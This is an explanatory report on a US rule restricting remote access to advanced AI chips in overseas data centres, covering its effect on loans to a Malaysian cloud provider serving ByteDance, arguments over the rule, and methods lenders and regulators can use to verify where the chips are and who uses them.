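Aolani had only recently begun inviting banks to join its $480 million loan when BIS released the rule. Within two days, bankers at five lenders had discussed withdrawing from the loan or not joining it, according to The Business Times. DBS, the Singapore bank arranging the loan, declined to comment.

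The banks were worried about breaking the law themselves as well as about getting their money back. US export rules forbid anyone to finance a controlled item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur, so a bank that pays for racks bound for an unlicensed Chinese customer could be breaking the rules.

Aolani is one of several borrowers in this position. Faisal summarises a Bloomberg report of 25 November on four loans, worth $7.8 billion in all, that faced delays, extra reviews or a shortage of lenders, though none had been cancelled. The largest is a $6.6 billion loan for Bridge Data Centres, whose Malaysian buildings serve ByteDance among others. One bank decided not to join a $372 million loan for Digital Halo, which has Alibaba as a customer.

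中财网 (2026), a Chinese financial news site, adds that a private credit fund withdrew from a $300 million loan for a data centre in Thailand. It also reports that DayOne, ByteDance's largest data-centre supplier, paused its plan to list shares in the United States.

Citigroup and JPMorgan added a clause to the Bridge loan that makes the borrower responsible for complying with US export controls and could let the lenders declare a default if it doesn't. A similar clause would protect Aolani's lenders less than it seems to, because if Aolani failed to get its licence and the banks called in the loan, they would take over racks that they could not freely sell in Malaysia.

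The Business Times' *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026) reports that lenders may require borrowers to show a US licence before they can draw money to buy chips, according to Manoj Purush of the law firm Reed Smith. This protects the bank but makes it harder for a small company like Aolani to finance an order. Aolani needs a firm order to support its licence application, a server maker will want a deposit for that order, and the bank won't provide the money until the licence arrives. Customer prepayments, new investors or Nvidia's credit support might cover the deposit.

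By 7 December banks were delaying plans to sell parts of such loans to other lenders because some borrowers might never get their licences, according to AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026). Faisal reports that Singapore bankers expected loans for AI chips in Southeast Asia to be delayed by six to twelve months. If Aolani's loans were delayed that long, the chips it expected in Malaysia in early 2027 might not arrive until late that year.

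### The case for the rule

The strongest argument for the new control is that it makes the rules consistent. BIS already restricted the sale of these chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and it calls the new control "a logical extension". In March, a ByteDance subsidiary could rent all 500 racks even though it could not buy them.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had exploited the gap for years and that the rule would help protect America's lead in AI.

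The rule is also narrower than a ban. ByteDance can rent a small number of chips without permission, use more for recommender systems and seek a licence for the rest. BIS will review licence applications case by case, and if it refuses every large one, this review will amount to a ban for a customer of ByteDance's size.

### The objections

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises questions about the choice of countries, the government's ability to enforce the rule and the cost of compliance.

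The choice of countries is open to criticism because C4ADS traced smuggled chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, and only Malaysia is on the list. A smuggler could declare a different destination. BIS can add countries, and the customer licence applies everywhere, but that licence depends on honest answers about who will use the chips, which a smuggler will not give.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may also struggle with the workload. It has to handle applications from five countries while existing data centres all face the same February deadline, and then judge what customers are doing on machines that its staff cannot see. BIS did not draft the rule itself. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the text was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at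 the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." This does not make the rule bad, but BIS's licensing officers would probably have noticed some of its ambiguities about how to count customers and linked sites.

Much of the burden falls on lawful providers. Singtel, Singapore's largest telecoms company, has said it will work with the Singapore government to get the clearances and licences it needs. A cloud company with no Chinese customers still has to wait for permission to expand in Malaysia, while an American competitor can ship under the exclusion and file a report. Washington may see that as an advantage, but it gives Malaysia and Singapore less reason to help with enforcement. They could reasonably ask why an American company's data centre in Johor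 is a smaller diversion risk than a local company's data centre nearby.

The rule may also push Chinese companies towards Chinese chips. Free Malaysia Today's *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026) reports that the three companies are revising their spending plans because of the restrictions on remote access and closer American scrutiny of Nvidia's business in China. This supports Nvidia's long-standing warning that controls make it lose business to competitors. But ByteDance would need enough Chinese chips, of sufficient quality, to replace the computing power of 36,000 B200s. If it can't get them, the rule will have slowed its AI research as intended, even though Nvidia will have lost the sale.

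### What the Remote Access Security Act would add

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, ten months before BIS issued the rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. The bill would amend it so that BIS could also regulate remote access. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014.

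The November rule avoids that problem by regulating the chips. BIS can stop a server maker from sending racks to a data centre because of how the data centre will use them, much as it can block the export of a machine tool to a missile factory, so it does not have to treat ByteDance's login as an export. The legal argument is fairly strong for racks that have not yet left the United States.

It is weaker for racks already running in Malaysia. If Aolani keeps renting the same racks to ByteDance for the same purpose, nothing has crossed a border or changed use. This may be why BIS threatens "future export restrictions" if Aolani misses the February deadline. BIS can clearly deny Aolani more chips, but its power to punish the continued rental is open to dispute. The bill would let BIS require a licence for the rental itself.

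The November rule covers overseas data centres, so it does not stop ByteDance from renting Blackwell chips in Texas, where no export takes place. The remote access bill would give BIS a power that could cover such rentals too, but BIS would still have to write the rules for using it.

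## How to check where the servers are and who uses them

Under the November rule, whether Aolani can keep ByteDance as a customer depends on who uses the racks, while a lender's security depends on where the racks are. An engineer in Beijing can use a rack that has never left Malaysia, so confirming a rack's location doesn't establish who uses it.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate the available checks by how reliably each would catch a violation. They base the ratings on their own judgement, not on tests.

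| Check | What it helps to establish | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Location | Low |
| On-site inspection | Location | High |
| Live video from the site | Location | Medium |
| Recall of randomly chosen chips | Location | High |
| Software that times a chip's replies | Location | High |
| Customer identity checks, and audits of them | User | Medium |
| Comparison of declared use with the customer's business | Use | Low |
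| Audits of the computing power each customer received | Use | Medium |

None of the checks on who uses the servers, or what they use them for, has a high rating, so a reviewer should expect to be more certain about where the servers are than about who is using them.

### Shipping and customs records

A reviewer can pick a random sample of racks and follow each one through the export declaration, the invoice, the air waybill and the landlord's receiving log. The serial numbers, quantities and addresses should match at every step. This catches careless diversion, but a smuggler can forge documents, and even genuine ones do not show where a rack went after delivery. BIS and US customs officers can see the electronic export declarations, but the public cannot, so a lender would have to ask Aivres for copies.

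Outside researchers rely on other countries' trade data. For its September 2026 study, C4ADS used Southeast Asian trade records to identify 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million in total, which is less than the price of three racks in the Malaysian plan. The average shipment was worth $268,000, a little more than Aivres charged Megaspeed for one H100 server.

In the same study, C4ADS searched government procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million as part of much larger contracts.

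A landlord's log of deliveries can settle such cases. In 2025 Singapore was investigating servers exported to Malaysia. Malaysia's investment minister said local investigators had found no evidence that the servers ever reached the data centre that had supposedly bought them, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia tightens rules on export of US AI chips*.

### Inspections

An inspector who visits the site can count racks and compare serial numbers, but needs a list of what should be there. BIS's licence and export records show how much a buyer has received in total, which may differ from what it still has. Most data centres do not have to keep inventory logs for BIS.

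Serial-number labels alone are weak evidence of where a server is. US prosecutors allege that three men linked to Supermicro showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers, in place of servers that had already gone to China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend that inspectors check the identity of the people who show them round and test whether the machines work. A stronger test is to have a running chip authenticate itself with its built-in secret key.

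Inspecting the site by live video costs less than a visit, but AI can now generate a convincing fake feed. The inspector should control the video connection and ask staff to do things they could not have prepared for, such as opening a particular rack.

Another proposal is for BIS to name a few chips at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver them to a nearby US embassy. A chip already in China would be hard to return in time. The check would be awkward for GB200 racks, where the chips share circuit boards, so Aolani might have to remove a whole compute tray with four B200s. BIS would also need a registry of who owns which chip.

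### What serial numbers revealed in China

The New York Times found restricted chips in China in December 2026 without visiting a data centre. Its reporters read hundreds of pages of filings with China's central bank, in which companies had listed servers as collateral for loans. The filings described the machines as "AI high-performance servers" or "modules" and gave their serial numbers, but did not mention Nvidia. The reporters compared the serial numbers with records on the websites of two server makers, Supermicro and Gigabyte, to find out which processors each machine contained.

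The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026) reports nearly 400 servers at companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui that have ties to Alice Huang. Most contained H100s or H200s, and 28 had Blackwell chips. The United States now allows sales of the H200 to China, but many of the filings predate that change.

A serial number can show whether a server holds prohibited chips by identifying its model. The Korea Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026) explains that the loan records Reuters reviewed listed up to 764 servers and modules but did not establish that they held such chips. A serial number can't show when or how a server entered China, and a loan filing is only the borrower's or lender's description of what the borrower owns.

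A server maker's sales records can show which customer bought a server. In late November Bloomberg identified the Gigabyte-built GB300 rack in Shanghai from a serial number in loan papers. The rack is 2 metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, and Nvidia's chief executive had once claimed that such systems were too big to smuggle, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Three days later Gigabyte said it had traced the serial numbers to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, but it did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai, according to CNA's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026).

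Gigabyte did not name the customer (Faisal, 2026, *Gigabyte Traces Banned Nvidia Blackwell Chips Found in Shanghai*). No public evidence connects that rack to Aolani, whose reported supplier was Aivres. A lender can still ask Aolani whether it has ever bought from Gigabyte.

None of the servers that the New York Times identified came from Aivres, but this is weak evidence about Aivres because the reporters matched serial numbers only against the other two makers' websites. The method also misses servers that haven't been pledged as collateral for a loan.

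### Software that estimates a chip's position

Location software relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A "landmark" server at a known address sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs it with its built-in key, which proves which chip is replying, and sends it back. The landmark server measures how long the round trip takes.

The time a chip takes to answer a server limits how far away it can be. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so the chip can be at most 150 kilometres away for each millisecond of delay. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds must be within 450 kilometres of it. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds, and about 26 through ordinary optical fibre.

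Each extra millisecond of delay from a slow network or the chip's processing can make the chip look up to 150 kilometres further away than it is. A reply after 30 milliseconds could come from Hong Kong or from a Malaysian site with a poor connection. Using several landmark servers in different directions narrows down the chip's position. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a way to calculate the furthest the chip could be from its claimed location in each direction.

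High accuracy matters most near a border with a restricted country, and Malaysia has no such border. A location estimate with an error of several hundred kilometres would still rule out China, but it would not show whether a rack was in Johor or Singapore, or which of two neighbouring buildings it was in.

The software has other weaknesses. Someone who controls the network can distort the timing, and someone who controls a landmark server can falsify the result. The software also can't locate a chip until the owner installs it and connects it to a network, so it would miss a rack that disappeared between the airport and the data centre.

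On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies to use its own monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional since its launch in December 2025. The requirement applies to "non-US Neocloud providers", which includes Aolani but may not include a telecoms company like Indosat. The Straits Times describes it more broadly, as applying to overseas chip buyers. Nvidia did not give a start date or say whether the requirement covers chips that customers have already installed. At the time, the tool monitored more than 100,000 chips, less than three times the number in the reported ByteDance cluster.

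The cloud company installs a small program on each machine. The program sends readings to Nvidia and collects signed evidence of each chip's identity and settings, which Nvidia checks daily or on demand. Nvidia explains the evidence checks in detail, but its technical description does not cover how the tool determines location or give a margin of error. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia is developing a method based on reply times, starting with Blackwell. A lender should ask whether the location on Aolani's dashboard comes from measured delays or from an address that Aolani entered.

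Fleet Intelligence shows only machines that the owner has enrolled, according to Nvidia's *User Interface Guide*. If the dashboard shows 450 racks in Malaysia, Aolani could have 450, or it could have 500 and not have enrolled 50 of them. Only a comparison with Aivres's delivery list would show which is true. The identity check also doesn't work on H100s, so it can't verify the older servers that Aolani leases to ByteDance.

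Suppliers have a commercial reason to cooperate. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that an executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server supplier with a hub in Malaysia, said his company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval. He also worried that the new US rules could end up "vilifying an entire region".

The Chip Security Act, a bill with support from both parties, would oblige the Secretary of Commerce to require location checks for exported advanced AI chips, regardless of which company designed or bought them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026, but it had not become law when Avellar and Grunewald published their paper in September. The bill doesn't specify a method, so timing a chip's replies could satisfy it.

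### Malaysia's permit rule

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone who exports high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia, or moves them through it to another country, needs a permit and must give 30 days' notice. The legal text may be much narrower than the announcement.

The directive rests on a law against weapons of mass destruction. According to *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), by the law firm Rahmat Lim, the directive on a plain reading requires exporters to give notice only if they know or have reason to suspect that the chips may support such weapons. A trader who sold a rack to a Chinese chatbot company could argue that the rule did not apply. The firm noted that the ministry might still expect notice in every case.

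Individuals who knowingly break the rule face up to ten years in prison. The maximum fine for a company is 20 million ringgit, or $5 million at four ringgit to the dollar, which is the reported price of one of Aolani's racks.

Malaysia said in 2025 that it was considering whether to add these chips to its main list of controlled goods, which would remove the argument about weapons. It had apparently not done so by July 2026, when its notice to the WTO (2026) still described them as "unlisted" goods. The permit rule covers only moving the hardware, so it does not restrict ByteDance's remote use of racks that stay in Malaysia.

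### Who is using the chips

A reviewer should start with the contract, which should state the customer, the number of chips and the permitted use, and bar the customer from passing capacity on to others without consent. The contract shows only what the parties agreed, so the reviewer has to compare it with evidence of what happened.

A subsidiary's name doesn't always show who owns it, as with ByteDance's Spring, so Aolani needs the customer's registration number and the name of each owner up to the top company. A Singapore company's audited accounts normally name its parent and whoever ultimately controls it. Commercial ownership databases make the search faster but can be incomplete or out of date.

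Aolani should also check who pays the bills, who guarantees the rent and who administers the account. If a Singapore company signs the contract but a company in Beijing pays, or the administrators use another company's email addresses, the named customer may be acting for someone else. Aolani has to keep checking after the customer signs, because the customer's owners and users can change.

An operator can see which account holds which machines, when people log in, which network addresses they use and how much data goes in and out, all without reading its customer's data. Monitoring software like Fleet Intelligence also shows how busy each chip is, how much power it draws and how heavily it uses its memory. A large training run tends to keep thousands of chips busy together for weeks, while the load from a chatbot rises and falls over the day with its users' activity.

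These readings do not show which model the customer is training or what data it uses. A login address may belong to a company network in Singapore even when the engineer is in Beijing. Aolani's Rafay software should produce separate records for each customer on shared machines. But if ByteDance rents whole servers, Aolani may see only one account, even if several ByteDance companies use it. ByteDance could also remove monitoring software from servers it controls, so the lease should require ByteDance to keep it running.

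Bills and usage logs are the best evidence of how much computing each customer received. Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors calculate this amount by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the time in use and the share of peak speed the chips reached. Auditors can then compare the result with the hours on the customer's bill.

This has to be done carefully for the November rule, which limits computing power at any one time, not the total amount of computing. Three hundred B200s running for a 30-day month provide 216,000 chip-hours. If ByteDance is billed for more than that, it had more than 300 chips on average. But a bill for 216,000 chip-hours or fewer does not prove that it stayed within the limit, because 3,000 chips would use that many in three days. The auditor needs the allocation log, which shows how many chips ByteDance had at each moment.

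Even a perfect log covers only one cloud company. A customer that rents from several can have far more computing power than any of them knows, unless the companies share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

### A worked check of a 500-rack site

No published report or record shows that any of Aolani's racks have left Malaysia, and no published inspection confirms that they are all there. If a site has all 500 GB200 racks from the reported plan, these records should agree.

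| Record | Who has it | What it should show |
|---|---|---|
| Sales invoices and packing lists | Aivres | 500 racks and the serial numbers of 9,000 compute trays |
| Export declarations and waybills | Aivres and the freight company | The same racks, weighing about 700 tonnes, sent to this site |
| Receiving log and floor plan | Landlord | The same 500 racks, each with a position |
| Power reading with every rack at full load | Landlord | About 66 megawatts for the racks alone |
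| Chip identity and location reports | Aolani and Nvidia | 36,000 B200s, all close to the site |
| Allocation log | Aolani | Every chip assigned to a customer, kept as a spare or under repair |
| Customer bills | Aolani | At most 25.9 million chip-hours in a 30-day month |

The check should begin with Aivres's delivery list, because Aivres may not have delivered all 500 racks. Aolani's totals suggest that it had only about 26,000 chips of all kinds before its latest expansion. If Aivres delivered 320 racks and the building contains 320, none are missing.

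An inspector who can't examine every rack should choose which ones to see at random. If 50 of the 500 were missing, a random sample of 28 would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing rack. If only five were missing, the inspector would have to look for about 225 racks for the same chance. Five racks would be worth $25 million at the reported price, almost twice the value of all the diverted shipments that C4ADS found. Small losses are therefore easier to find with software that reports on every chip.

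An ordinary electricity bill would not reveal 50 missing racks, because average consumption varies too much with how busy the chips are. A short test at full load might, since 450 racks would draw about 59 megawatts, while all 500 would draw 66.

Some mismatches are harmless. For example, a count of 18,000 may refer to superchips rather than individual chips. Mismatches can also arise when failed chips are replaced. A study of 1,056 older Nvidia chips, cited by Avellar and Grunewald, found that the operator replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a cluster of this size would need about 160 replacements a year. Each replacement should have a repair record, and any part sent abroad should have export papers.

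It is much more serious if a tray that Aivres delivered is in neither the building nor the repair log, if one serial number turns up in two places, or if a machine has the right label but fails its identity check when switched on. A group of racks that stops reporting on the same day may only have lost its network connection, but someone should inspect it in person before the next loan payment.

The most important check on who uses the servers is to compare the allocation log with the US licence, if Aolani gets one. If the licence allows a named ByteDance company to use 10,000 chips and the log shows 12,000, the use exceeds the licence even if every rack is in the right place. Chips that are busy but appear on nobody's bill also need an explanation. Aolani may be testing them, or someone may be using them without a contract. Idle chips on a customer's bill are less worrying, because a customer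 that rents a whole cluster may have to pay for chips it does not use.
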